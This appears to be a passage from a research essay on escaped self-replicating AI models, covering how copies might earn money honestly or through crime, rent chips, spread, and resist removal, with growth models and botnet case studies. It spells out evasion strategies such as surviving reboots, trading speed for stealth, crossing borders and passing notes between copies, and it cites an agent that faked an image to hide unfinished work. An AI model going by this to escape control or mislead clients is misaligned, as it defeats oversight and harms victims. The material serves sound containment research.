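The time a copy needs to reproduce depends only on the ratio of its income to its rent. A copy of either model that earns 25% more than its rent needs four weeks to save for a successor, but a copy of the large model has to find almost 19 times as much paid work. GLM-5.2 would fit on eight H100s, for a total of $23.60 an hour, if it were compressed to half a byte per parameter, but it would lose some accuracy.

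The small model's threshold is less than half the US federal minimum wage. A chip can also work on many pieces of text at once, so a copy handling 20 simple jobs in parallel would need to earn only 15 cents an hour from each.

Hourly rental prices for H100 chips vary a lot. In mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gave $2.74 as the price in completed rentals and $3.53 as the median advertised price. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated October 2026) found a range from $1.49 to $6.98. Amazon charged $47.76 an hour for a server with eight H100s, or about $6 a chip.

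Chip rents have also risen since January 2026, by 35% for H100s and 160% for H200s, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. A copy running on H200s would therefore have to earn 2.6 times as much to cover its rent as it would have at the start of the year. More efficient models may still make up the difference by doing more paid work on the same chip.

### What agents have earned honestly

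Qu and colleagues think self-funding agents are a near-term possibility, but they concede that there is little evidence of agents supporting themselves over long periods. One of their examples, an agent that a person had built for the purpose, published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. That is $1.19 an hour, or 40% of the rent on an H100.

Their most successful example is Truth Terminal, a chatbot with a social media account and a cryptocurrency wallet, which the BBC described in 2025 as a crypto millionaire. A million dollars would rent an H100 for almost 39 years. But the money was a windfall that came from the chatbot's fame as a novelty, and a thousand copies couldn't each have repeated it. Qu and colleagues note that most agents with their own wallets depend on a single source of income, usually the launch of a joke cryptocurrency, and that a change in one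 platform's rules can end that income.

The newest test of ordinary business, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, came out in December 2026. The company had three of the strongest available models, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon, start five real businesses each. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each business began with $1,000 and ran for 77 hours without human help. The models had to think of something to sell, build a website and find customers.

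All 15 businesses lost money. The average loss was $203 for Claude, $89 for GPT and $256 for Gemini. 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), a Chinese news report, counts 12 orders, 11 of them Claude's, and gives revenue of $698. Even if all the revenue went to Claude's five businesses, they averaged only about $1.80 an hour each before expenses. GPT had the smallest average loss even though it sold nothing. It had concluded that doing nothing would be most profitable, which Andon Labs attributed more to pessimism than to data.

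Three days is a very short time to judge a business, and most human founders would also have lost money. The rules banned unsolicited messages to potential customers and required easy refunds, but a replicator would not have to follow these rules. On the other hand, Andon Labs gave each business a US bank account, a debit card and a way to take card payments, which an escaped model would have to get for itself or do without.

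In a much longer Andon Labs experiment, an agent called Luna, based on Claude, has managed a shop in San Francisco since April 2026, with a starting budget of $100,000. After about five months, just over $60,000 was left, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026). The shop had taken in about $20,000, roughly what Luna's use of Claude had cost, which left nothing for rent, wages or stock. (Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* had earlier put the loss at $62,000, possibly by mistaking the remaining balance for the loss.) Anthropic's AI shopkeeper, Claudius, also lost money while it ran its shop alone.

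Luna has also needed people for more than stacking shelves. The Free Press Journal's *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* reports that Andon Labs helped with permits and is the legal employer of the staff. The company also prompted Luna to review an employee's attendance, then carried out the dismissal Luna recommended. A shop is a poor model for a replicator because it requires a lease. Luna's good behavior may also account for some of the losses. It grants every request for time off, and Andon Labs' founder told reporters that more ruthless models had made more money in other tests.

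Freelance work done entirely on a computer would suit a replicator better. The Remote Labor Index, a test built from real freelance projects, measures how often an agent's work is at least as good as what a paid professional delivered. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes 240 projects that together took people over 6,000 hours and were worth more than $140,000, or about $583 each. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects when the test came out in 2025. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%.

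If clients paid the full price for each acceptable project and nothing for the others, Fable 5 would have earned an average of $92 per attempt (15.8% of $583). The center allowed it to spend up to $150 on each project, though many cost less. Fable 5 would therefore have made money only if its average cost was below $92. Opus 4.8, an older Claude model with a success rate of 8.3% and a limit of $50, would have earned about $49 per attempt, so it would have roughly broken even in the worst case.

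A replicator would pay for chips rather than for access to a hosted model. At late-2026 prices, $92 would rent one H100 for 31 hours or a server with eight H200s for 1 hour and 40 minutes. A frontier-size copy would need the server, so it would have to finish each attempt quickly or work on several at once. A small copy could run on the single H100 and would have plenty of time, but its success rate would probably be far below 15.8%.

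These estimates assume that somebody hires the agent. An agent that failed five times out of six would soon collect terrible reviews, and some of its failures would look like fraud. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a redesigned bathroom that it hadn't properly modeled in 3D, and a client would have noticed only by opening the 3D file.

But Qu and colleagues point out that an agent needs to be profitable only in some narrow line of work, and only some of the time. The center's results make this more plausible, because models did not fail most often on the projects that took people longest. Models took minutes to finish some coding and digital art that would have taken a person hours. If a copy could tell in advance which projects it would complete, each one would bring in $583, enough to rent the eight-H200 server for more than ten hours.

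A strong model could therefore quite likely already cover its rent for a while in some niche, if a person helped set up its accounts. The evidence that a copy could do so reliably and by itself is much weaker. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI tried six leading models on tasks from its own work, and that none met the standard it expects of an employee.

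### Crime as a source of income

A replicator might earn more by breaking the law. Qu and colleagues worry that an agent which adjusts its behavior to maximize income will drift into crime if crime pays better, even if its developer meant it to do legal work. They expect good alignment training to make this less likely but not impossible. Criminals could also launch an agent to commit crimes from the start.

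No public financial records exist for a criminal replicator, so the best guide to how much one might earn is how much human criminals take. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received reports of $16.6 billion in losses for 2024. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, estimated that victims of ransomware (malicious software that locks files until the owner pays) paid about $814 million that year. Both totals vary a lot from year to year.

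A simple formula converts income into chips:

G = R / (8,760 × p)

G is the number of chips a replicator could rent all year, R is its yearly income, p is the hourly price of a chip, and 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. At $2.50 an hour, the low end of the range Palisade reported for an H100, a replicator earning $1 billion a year could rent about 45,700 chips. The table uses the higher prices of November 2026.

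| Yearly income | H100s, each running one small copy | Or frontier-size copies on eight H200s each |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 39 | 2 |
| $166 million (1% of losses reported to the FBI for 2024) | 6,400 | 340 |
| $814 million (all ransomware payments in 2024) | 31,500 | 1,700 |
| $1 billion | 38,700 | 2,100 |
| $16.6 billion (all losses reported to the FBI for 2024) | 642,000 | 34,400 |

The larger rows show what a replicator could rent if it took over a whole criminal market, so they are upper limits. Human gangs already receive that money and would compete to keep it. Victims' losses also overstate what criminals can spend, since banks recover some of the money and launderers take a share of the rest. To reach these figures, a replicator would also have to spend all its income on renting chips, leaving nothing to cover failed attempts or replace lost accounts.

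Ransomware payments fell by about a third between 2023 and 2024, according to Chainalysis, partly because of police operations and more victims refusing to pay. An AI that took even a tenth of the ransomware market would presumably attract at least as much attention as the largest gangs do now.

These ceilings apply to crime as it was in 2024, however, and replicators might make the market bigger. The total could exceed the $16.6 billion that victims reported to the FBI, because many victims never report their losses and cheap AI labor could make it worthwhile to defraud people who have too little money to interest a human criminal. But even $16.6 billion would rent only a modest share of the world's computing power. Epoch AI's estimates imply that companies had sold about 32 million H100-equivalents by mid-2026. Renting 1% of them, the share that one skeptic predicted rogue agents would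 never exceed for inference, would cost about $8.3 billion a year, half of the reported losses.

Even a small criminal income would be enough for a replicator to survive. If it stole $1 million a year, a small sum for organized crime, it could keep 39 small copies running without anyone noticing that an AI was behind the thefts. The need for income is therefore a much weaker obstacle to surviving in the wild than to becoming powerful.

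### From money to chips

Copies that earned enough money might still be unable to rent chips. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reported that providers had sold out of every type of GPU for on-demand rental early in the year, and that customers who had chips wouldn't give them up. The price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026. In a shortage, a provider can choose its customers, and it has little reason to prefer an unknown one that might disappear.

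An AI system also has no legal identity, so it can't open a bank account in its own name. Qu and colleagues think self-funding agents would rely on cryptocurrency, because any person or program that holds a wallet's keys controls the money. Some services already accept cryptocurrency for inference and cloud servers, and companies including Google are developing ways for software to make payments without a person approving each one. But these services cover only part of the market, so a replicator limited to them will have less choice and may pay more.

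Having money also doesn't protect a copy from being shut down by its provider. Qu and colleagues call an agent "economically self-sustained" once it covers its costs, but they stress that it still depends on a particular server or account. If the provider closes the account, the agent survives only if another copy is already running elsewhere or it has already arranged for one to start.

A human partner could solve the identity problem by opening the accounts, but would probably want a share of the income in return. Qu and colleagues expect arrangements that pay the developer to appear before fully independent agents do. If a small copy earns $3.69 an hour, with a surplus of 74 cents, and gives half the surplus to its partner, it will reproduce every eight weeks instead of every four. The partner could also shut the copy down by closing the account, and police could arrest the partner.

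Providers also watch for misuse, mainly because unpaid bills and stolen cards cost them money. They might notice even a small replicator that pays on time if it opened many accounts quickly or if victims' complaints led back to its servers. Qu and colleagues recommend that providers look for unusual patterns of automated renting and require proof that a person is involved in sensitive transactions. They think such controls would make self-funding agents rarer but not eliminate them. This seems right for small numbers of copies, since one careless provider can host a few dozen.

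Competition may limit honest income more than any of these controls do. One argument in the 2024 debate about ARA is that ordinary companies will offer the same services first. Their AI systems will also find customers, rent servers and start more copies of themselves, but under human ownership. Companies will expand as long as this work pays more than the chips cost, and their expansion will lower the price of the work or raise the price of chips until little profit remains.

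An escaped model would be at a disadvantage in that market. A company that signed a one-year contract in March pays $2.35 an hour for an H100, while a replicator renting by the hour in November would pay about $2.95. If the company cut its prices until each H100 earned $2.60 an hour, it would still make a profit and the replicator would run out of money. The company could also use a better model, sign contracts with customers and show them its record with past clients.

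Copies would also compete with one another. If customers spend $1 million a year on some service, that income can support 39 small copies at November prices, however many try to provide it. A replicator that found a profitable niche would fill it after a few rounds of copying and then have to find another. The early success of one copy is therefore weak evidence of how many the market could support.

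Competition from legitimate companies is likely to push replicators toward crime, where those companies won't compete. Replicators will still face human criminals with AI tools, who can run the same open-weight models. Crime also leaves victims who complain, and a computing provider that would otherwise ignore a customer will usually close the account if police ask about it.

### Identity rules for cloud customers

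Governments could make renting harder by requiring cloud companies to find out who their customers are, as banks must. The US Department of Commerce (2024) proposed a rule that would have made American cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers. Crowell & Moring's *Who IaaS Your Foreign Customer* (2024) explains that each provider would have had to set up a formal identification program. The proposal rested on a 2021 executive order about malicious hacking and a 2023 order about AI. President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, and the proposal doesn't appear to have become a binding rule. Even if it had, it targeted foreign customers, so its effect on a replicator with an American partner would have been limited.

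A newer rule took effect on November 19, 2026, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around export restrictions by using chips in other countries remotely. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers need a license if they know their chips will go into a data center that provides a large amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo, or to companies with parent companies there.

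The threshold equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Renting that many would cost $19 million a year, so a replicator could support several hundred small copies and stay well below the threshold. The threshold also doesn't apply to customers from most countries.

The rule may still make anonymous renting somewhat harder. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes a "know your customer" component that requires suppliers to ask whether a foreign data center's customers come from the restricted countries and to treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. Data centers will therefore need better records of who owns the companies they serve and where those companies are located. But the rule doesn't require anyone to check whether a person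 or an AI is operating the account.

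## How fast a population would grow and whether it could be shut down

Identity checks for cloud customers and better passwords on household devices would make it harder for escaped models to get machines. The population shrinks whenever defenders remove copies faster than the remaining ones can replace them, so defenders don't need to block every attempt to spread or shut down every copy at once.

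### A model of growth and removal

Epidemiologists use a simple equation for infections that people can catch more than once, and it works for replicators too:

dN/dt = bN(1 − N/M) − dN

N is the number of running copies, and dN/dt is how fast that number changes. M is the number of copies the available machines can hold. The spreading rate, b, is how many new copies each copy makes per day while free machines are plentiful, and d is the removal rate. The term in brackets is the share of capacity still free, so when half the capacity is in use, each copy spreads at half the rate b.

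While N is small compared with M, (1 − N/M) is close to 1 and the equation is roughly dN/dt = (b − d)N. The population grows if b exceeds d and dies out if it doesn't. Growth slows as free machines run out and stops when b(1 − N/M) = d, so the population settles at N = M(1 − d/b).

Suppose the number of copies of a replicator doubles every 5 days when nobody removes any. Then b is 0.14 a day (the natural logarithm of 2, divided by 5). If nothing limits its growth, one copy becomes 133,000 after 17 doublings, or about 85 days. That is as many copies as a botnet the size of Kimwolf could run.

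Suppose a clean-up removes 92% of copies in 14 days. If defenders work at a steady rate, the removal rate d is about 0.18 a day. That is higher than the replication rate b, so the population dies out, but starting from 133,000 copies, it would take eight or nine months to lose the last one. The same clean-up can't eliminate a replicator that doubles every 3 days, because its b is about 0.23. That population levels off at about 22% of M, or 29,000 copies if the machines can hold 133,000. The clean-up can eliminate a population only if its doubling time is longer than about 3.8 days.

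A small population can also die out by chance. In the random version of this model, the descendants of a single copy eventually die out with probability d/b, which is 78% for the replicator that doubles every 3 days. Premise 4 of the evolutionary argument is that a single survivor can start the spread again. In this model, a lone survivor would do so about 22% of the time, but at least one of ten scattered survivors would do so about 92% of the time.

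### Where the 92% comes from

In October, Anthropic's researchers suggested that internet providers could spot unusual traffic and quarantine infected homes. According to NDTV's *Could AI Infect Your Smart TV?*, they said quarantining had cleared 92% of Mirai infections in 14 days, compared with 74% when nobody told customers about their infections. Both figures come from *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019), a study of one medium-sized European provider with several million customers.

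From November 2017 to April 2018, the provider randomly divided 123 customers with Mirai infections into three groups. It quarantined 40, limiting them to 41 approved websites until they reported a fix, asked staff for help or had waited 30 days. Another 40 received only an email, and 43 were not notified for two weeks. The researchers also followed infections on the provider's business network, where nobody received a warning. The table also shows the removal rate each result implies and what the model predicts at that rate.

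| What the provider did | Clean after 14 days | d per day | If copies double every 5 days | If copies double every 3 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantined the connection | 92% | 0.18 | Dies out | Levels off at 22% of M |
| Sent an email only | 77% | 0.105 | 24% of M | 55% of M |
| Nothing | 74% | 0.096 | 31% of M | 58% of M |
| Nothing (business network) | 58% | 0.062 | 55% of M | 73% of M |

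So the slower replicator dies out only under quarantine, and even that result is uncertain. It rests on only 40 customers, so the true clean-up rate could easily be as low as 80%, which would put d at 0.115 and let the slower replicator survive. The provider also quarantined only the customers it knew were infected, and the daily report it relied on picked up roughly a tenth of the infected connections the researchers could see with their own sensors. If it had quarantined only one infected home in ten, the average d would have been about 0.105, no better than sending emails.

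Most of the clean-up happened without the provider's help. Mirai stays in a device's working memory, so switching the device off removes it, and about 37% of the infections in the group that was not notified disappeared within an hour. A replicator that saved its weights to storage and restarted with the device would lose far fewer copies when devices were switched off. Quarantine raised the removal rate by only about 0.08 a day. If d were only that 0.08, a replicator that doubled every 5 days would level off at about 39% of M.

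Of 97 customers whom the provider had quarantined in an earlier phase, only five showed signs of reinfection in the next five months, which favors the defenders. Çetin and colleagues couldn't explain why so few did, because vulnerable devices in their laboratory caught Mirai again within minutes. The model assumes that a cleaned machine is immediately available again. If most cleaned machines stay clean, M shrinks as the clean-up goes on, and the population settles at a lower level than the table shows.

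Later evidence points the same way but is weaker. *Am I Infected?* (2025), a study of a service that lets people test their home networks, found that 59 of 67 users who came back after a malware warning were clean, though people who test twice are probably more careful than most. Among users who came back after a warning about a security weakness, only half had fixed any of the weaknesses found, so it seems easier to remove malware than to fix the weakness that let it in.

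### Doubling times from under an hour to several days

Anthropic's researchers expect a replicator on household devices to have "a doubling time of days", and they compared its spread to a swarm of fruit flies. Palisade's work suggests much faster growth. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* describes a public simulator in which Palisade extrapolated from its test results. In the simulation, Claude Opus produced 13,000 copies within 12 hours, which means doubling about every 53 minutes.

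A simple calculation gives the same number. Each replication in Palisade's tests took 30 to 60 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 81% of the time. If every copy makes one attempt every 45 minutes, the population grows 1.81-fold each round. After 12 hours, or 16 rounds, one copy would become about 13,000 (1.81^16).

The result depends heavily on the 81% success rate, but the new machines would be running Qwen3.5-122B, which succeeds only 19% of the time. At that rate, the same 16 rounds would produce only 16 copies. Qwen3.6-27B, with a 33% success rate, would produce about 96.

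The simulator also assumes an unlimited supply of targets like those in the tests (M is infinite) and apparently leaves out removal (d is zero). Air and colleagues acknowledge that real targets with suitable chips are much scarcer. In Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, the security expert Jamieson O'Reilly compares the test environments to "soft jelly" and expects a much less frightening outcome on a company network with even moderate monitoring.

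Anthropic's estimate is slower mainly because of the hardware. At the speed of cheap TV boxes, a small model would need at least 28 hours to get inference running on one unfamiliar device. Tom's Hardware multiplies this by two million devices and gets about 6,300 years of work for a single agent, but the agents would work in parallel. If each device could run a copy and each copy took 28 hours to set up another, the copies would reach two million devices after 21 doublings, in less than four weeks.

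A copy spread over 15 devices has more trouble reproducing. If owners clean their devices at the quarantine rate of 0.18 a day, the copy loses 2.7 devices a day. Gemma, the model Anthropic ran in this way, would need three to six days to work out the setup for one new device, so the copy would stop working long before it could reproduce.

A doubling time of days is a reasonable guess for a replicator that has to reason its way into every device. It could spread much faster through a common type of device by saving the commands that worked and running them as an ordinary script on every device of that type. The first TV box of a given model might take days, and the next thousand only minutes each. According to NDTV, the researchers think agents are getting better at passing their adaptations on to future copies.

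Ordinary worms, which don't have to reason, spread even faster. In a simulation reported in *IoT Security* (2018), the Mirai worm took over more than 99% of 1,270 vulnerable devices within 31 seconds. The simulated network had only 65,536 addresses to search, whereas the internet has about four billion, so a real outbreak takes much longer.

To stop a replicator that doubles every 5 days, defenders have to remove the average copy within about a week, which people can do by hand if they know where the copies are. If it doubles every 53 minutes, they have to remove the average copy within 76 minutes, which only automatic systems could manage. But the faster replicator needs servers with expensive chips, and the owners of those servers have much more reason to monitor them than people have to monitor their televisions.

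### What happened to earlier botnets

If the model is roughly right, botnets should persist at some lower level when clean-up is weak and disappear only when it is strong. Çetin and colleagues saw something like this at the provider they studied, where the number of infected customers per day fell from around 150 to fewer than 80 by the end of the experiment but didn't reach zero. Infected devices on other networks were presumably still attacking the provider's customers.

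Conficker, a worm that infected millions of Windows computers from late 2008, shows how slow removal can be. In 2009 a group of companies and researchers cut off its operators' control by taking over the internet addresses it contacted for instructions. Yet *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari et al., 2015) found that nearly a million machines were still infected six years later. If the population started at 5 million, it shrank at a rate of about 0.0007 a day, roughly 250 times slower than the 0.18 a day for quarantined Mirai infections. Conficker survived reboots and did little that an owner would notice after its operators lost control.

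In January 2021, police from eight countries seized the servers that controlled the Emotet botnet and used them to send infected computers a program timed to delete the malware in April. By November Emotet was spreading again, because the operators of another botnet, TrickBot, had installed a new version on machines they already controlled. The police had cut the number of infected computers almost to zero, but they couldn't delete the software from its makers' own computers, and open model weights would be even harder to get rid of.

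The equation leaves out relaunches of this kind. Suppose people start ten new copies a day of the replicator that doubles every 5 days, while the quarantine-level clean-up continues. The population then settles at about 240 copies instead of dying out. This nuisance lasts as long as people keep launching copies, but it stays small unless b rises above d.

Mirai has lasted partly because its source code is public and criminals keep using it to make new versions that attack other kinds of device. *Can ISPs help mitigate IoT malware?*, which examined more than four years of infection data, still counted the Mirai family among the dominant types of malware for household devices. Kimwolf has also kept changing. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a seventh version with stronger attack tools and a control system that is harder to take down.

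These cases are evidence that replicators would be hard to eliminate. They are weaker evidence that persistent malware keeps growing, since Conficker shrank for years without anyone eradicating it. Conficker and Emotet also relied on commands from addresses or servers that defenders could seize, whereas a replicator with its own weights wouldn't need outside commands.

### Replicators that adapt and defenders with AI

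The model treats b, d and M as fixed, but an adapting replicator could change all three. A traditional worm carries a fixed set of attacks, so M shrinks as owners repair the flaws it uses. The Toronto worm correctly identified an average of 31 flaws per run and worked out an attack for each target as it went. Guan and colleagues argue that repairing one flaw therefore closes only one of its paths.

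Adaptation could also lower d. Copies might learn to restart after a reboot, use less of a device's power or stay inactive while defenders search. However, TechRadar reports Anthropic's view that a replicator has to trade stealth against speed, and that this helps defenders. In the equation, the level at which the population settles depends on the ratio d/b, so a replicator that halved its spreading rate to halve its removal rate would settle at the same level. One that doubles only every 10 days but gets d down to 0.03 would settle at 57% of M, compared with 22% for the faster and noisier replicator in the earlier example.

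If copies vary, selection will favor those that make more new copies before being shut down, so the surviving population may grow slowly and attract little attention. At first, this fits the view that escaped models would be a nuisance rather than a takeover threat, but the population could change its behavior once it had spread.

Defenders can use AI to slow a population's growth. Guan and colleagues suggest adapting their worm to find and repair flaws before an attacker uses them, and dividing networks so that one infected machine can't reach all the others. As with vaccination, repairs can stop the spread without covering every machine. If copies have to search longer as vulnerable machines become rarer, b falls in proportion to the share of machines that are still vulnerable. For the replicator that doubles every 3 days, repairing just over 22% of machines would bring b below 0.18, and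 the population would then die out.

That calculation assumes that the repairs close every opening the replicator can use and that clean-up continues at the quarantine rate. Without quarantine, at a d of 0.096, defenders would have to repair about 58% of the machines. If the replicator kept finding new flaws, they would have to keep making repairs, which AI makes easier for anyone who maintains their systems. In October, Anthropic announced a program to bring its models and engineers to the companies that supply and protect power grids and water systems, according to ETV Bharat. Programs like this help organizations that want to be defended, but they don't protect devices that nobody maintains, such as a forgotten TV box.

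### Abandoned machines and national borders

Many of the most likely hosts have nobody to fix their security flaws. Some companies that made insecure household devices have since gone out of business, according to the Irish Times. Bouwmeester, Turcios Rodriguez and colleagues observe that many devices will remain open to attack, often without their owners knowing.

Cao, Guan and colleagues (2017), in *Hey, you, keep away from my device*, designed a way to protect devices that can't receive updates. The owner reboots the device at an agreed time, which clears the Mirai malware from its memory. The manufacturer immediately breaks in with a harmless version of Mirai that removes rival versions and closes the openings they use. If the device later stops reporting to the manufacturer's server, the server breaks in again. The prototype worked, but the method needs a cooperative owner and a manufacturer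 that still exists, so it doesn't work for the most neglected devices.

Some devices are infected before anyone plugs them in. According to a summary by Claremont Graduate University (2025), researchers found three ways that malware reached devices in BADBOX 2.0, another network of hijacked Android devices: it was already installed when the device was sold, it was downloaded from a server when the owner first switched the device on, or it came with an app from an unofficial store. Each new shipment of infected devices adds to N, whatever the values of b and d.

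A few neglected machines can keep a population going. In the Mirai study, quarantine cleared 88% of devices within five days but only another 4% in the following nine. By those figures, devices stayed infected for an average of about three days during the two weeks. If the number of copies would double every five days without shutdowns, each copy has to last about seven days on average to replace itself. If the last 8% of devices stayed infected for another two months each, the overall average would exceed seven days, and the population would survive a clean-up that removed 92% of it in two weeks.

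Internet providers are in the best position to reach these machines, since Çetin and colleagues found more than 87% of Mirai infections on home broadband networks. Providers could also scan for vulnerable devices and isolate them before anything infects them, an approach discussed in *Internet Service Providers' and Individuals' Attitudes, Barriers, and Incentives to Secure IoT* (2022). But quarantine is costly, as Noroozian notes in *Can ISPs Help Mitigate IoT Malware*, and the provider pays for it while other networks get most of the benefit. Çetin and colleagues expected these weak incentives to make quarantine hard to use widely. Governments could require or subsidize it. They can also reduce M by regulating manufacturers, and Britain has already banned default passwords on new devices.

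Such rules apply only within a country's borders, which replicators can easily cross. Palisade's chain of copies passed through four countries in less than three hours. In January 2025 the FBI announced that it had deleted a Chinese spying program called PlugX from more than 4,000 computers, but its court orders covered only machines in the United States. A replicator could survive in countries that don't join a clean-up and keep reinfecting computers in those that do. Police in several countries did act together against Emotet, though they had months to prepare and a small number of servers to seize.

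Governments would also have to agree on what they were fighting. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played the American president's senior security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Working out who or what was responsible proved essential to shaping other countries' responses. A country that mistook an attack by a replicating AI for one by a foreign government might retaliate against a government whose help it needed.

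### Emergency options

If ordinary removal failed and the AI threatened human survival, governments might consider more drastic options. Vermeer (2025) examined three of them in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, written for RAND, an American research organization. Each could in principle have global reach, and the United States might be able to carry it out alone and at short notice. Vermeer describes the costs in words but gives no monetary estimates.

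| Option | What it would involve | Main costs | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic pulse | Exploding nuclear weapons in space to damage electronics below | Widespread damage to power grids and communications; possible nuclear retaliation | Buildings shield computers, and the AI could return from backups |
| Internet shutdown | Disabling the systems that direct traffic, or the main physical junctions | Severe disruption of finance, public safety and infrastructure | Traffic can take other routes, and running copies survive |
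| Counter-AI tools | Releasing programs that spread by themselves and starve or delete the rogue AI | People might lose control of the tools, or the tools might do unintended harm | Nobody has built them, and a stronger AI might defeat them |

In the model, the pulse would reduce M by destroying machines. Vermeer estimates that one explosion would produce a strong enough field over about 100,000 square kilometers, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take around 150 explosions. Nobody can say how many computers would fail, because a windowless metal building alone cuts the field tenfold. The explosions would look like a first strike to other nuclear powers. The pulse would also destroy equipment that people needed to fight what remained of the AI. Vermeer thinks the pulse may not be a viable option.

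An internet shutdown would reduce b. One method is to target the companies whose networks form the internet's backbone, but most of them are probably outside the United States. Another is to target the 13 root servers of the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Vermeer considers this more manageable because only twelve organizations run these servers, and nine of them have headquarters in the United States. Without the root servers, most name lookups would fail after about a day, but an AI could use the numerical addresses directly.

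The third method is to disconnect the internet's physical junctions. There are more than 1,000 exchange points and over 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but private links and satellites would still carry some.

Even a perfect internet shutdown would only stop the spread (b = 0), and people would still have to remove the existing copies. If they did so at the rates in the Mirai study, a population of 133,000 would take about two months to disappear at the quarantine rate and about four months at the rate for customers who were not notified. Few countries could do without the internet for that long. People would also have to coordinate the clean-up without it, so the removal rate d would probably fall.

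Of the three options, only counter-AI tools would raise d. Vermeer describes "digital vermin", which would copy themselves onto the same machines as the rogue AI and use up its computing power, and a "hunter/killer AI", which would track down copies and delete them. A hunter could draw on whole data centers, while its target would rely on hijacked devices. But to keep up with an adaptable opponent, the hunter might need so much independence that people couldn't be sure of controlling it. Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other two options but calls them highly speculative.

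Vermeer concludes that existing tools may not stop a rogue AI that has already spread worldwide, so governments should concentrate on prevention and make joint plans before a crisis. The paper covers only the most extreme case, an AI that is tied into vital systems and can survive without human maintenance. It sets aside local measures such as isolating networks or cutting power to particular data centers, which Vermeer says would probably be better when defenders know where the AI is running. For a replicator that runs on TV boxes and doubles every few days, quarantine and repairs would do far less damage than any of the three emergency options.

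## Whether escaped models would keep up with newer ones

Quarantine and repairs that contain a replicator this year could fail next year if it improves faster than its pursuers. The containment argument assumes that escaped models will fall behind. The experiments on copying can't settle whether they will, because copying a model to new hardware is different from a model improving itself, as The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) points out. A copied weight file has exactly the abilities of the original. To improve, a replicator has to write down what it learns, retrain its weights, or replace them with the weights of someone else's newer model.

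### Notes passed from copy to copy

Anthropic's October experiments tested the effect of written notes. Copies of Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, tried to get inference running on new hardware, and each left notes for the next. Infobae reports that the first generation succeeded 45% of the time and later generations between 61% and 84%. According to Digital Trends, the 84% came in the fifth generation. Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*, a Czech news report, describes the improvement as the model learning from its own failures.

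But every generation had the same weights. The only difference was the notes, which each copy read before starting and then added to. Without the notes, success would presumably fall back to about 45%. On an unfamiliar kind of device, they would help only where the old problems came up again.

The benefit is also limited. Anthropic estimated that this model would need at least 28 hours to set up inference at the speed of a cheap TV box. If every attempt takes that long, raising the success rate from 45% to 84% cuts the average time per success from 62 hours to 33. Perfect notes would save only another five hours, so the notes can nearly double the speed of this step but can't double it again. They also take up memory, which small devices have little of, and a copy can pass on mistaken advice as easily as good advice.

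Notes do have the big advantage that text travels in about a second. One copy's discovery could reach thousands of others, and a stronger model could write instructions for weaker ones. The small model couldn't identify useful questions to ask when Anthropic let it consult Claude Opus 4.8, but ready-made instructions might avoid that problem.

The skeptic who updated the containment argument in August 2026 conceded that replicators might develop better prompts and harnesses, but saw no reason they would do so faster than the rest of the economy. Another participant in that debate thought a specialized harness reliably advances a model by about six months. If so, a replicator could make up for one modest lag by building a harness, although defenders can build them too.

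### What a population could train

Retraining changes the weights, so it can produce a more capable model. A common estimate of the work involved is

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training text

The table assumes that each H100 performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, about 40% of its peak. A budget of $1 million a year would rent about 40 H100s, and all the ransomware payments of 2024 would rent about 30,000. The last column uses Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's computing power in 2025. The largest job is based on one analyst's guess that Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, took about 10^27 operations to train.

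| Training job | 40 H100s | 30,000 H100s | 1.7 million H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune a 27-billion-parameter model on 1 billion tokens | 2.8 hours | Under a minute | Under a minute |
| Train the same model from scratch on 15 trillion tokens | 4.8 years | 2.3 days | 1 hour |
| Train a frontier model (10^27 operations) | 2,000 years | 2.6 years | 17 days |

Almost any replicator with data-center chips could fine-tune a model. One method, distillation, trains a smaller model on a larger one's output. A small model can generate about 2,000 tokens a second on an H100, so 40 H100s could generate a billion tokens in about three and a half hours. A large teacher model would take longer. Replicators can also measure their progress unusually clearly, because a new copy either responds or doesn't, so we should expect them to get better at narrow skills such as breaking into a common device. But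 distillation mostly transfers abilities the teacher already has, so it wouldn't by itself put a replicator ahead of the best existing models.

The estimated training times for 30,000 chips are too short. A large training run needs chips that are joined by very fast connections and left undisturbed for weeks, but a replicator's chips would be scattered among many owners, some of whom would take them back. Researchers also do many smaller experiments before the final run to find out what is worth training.

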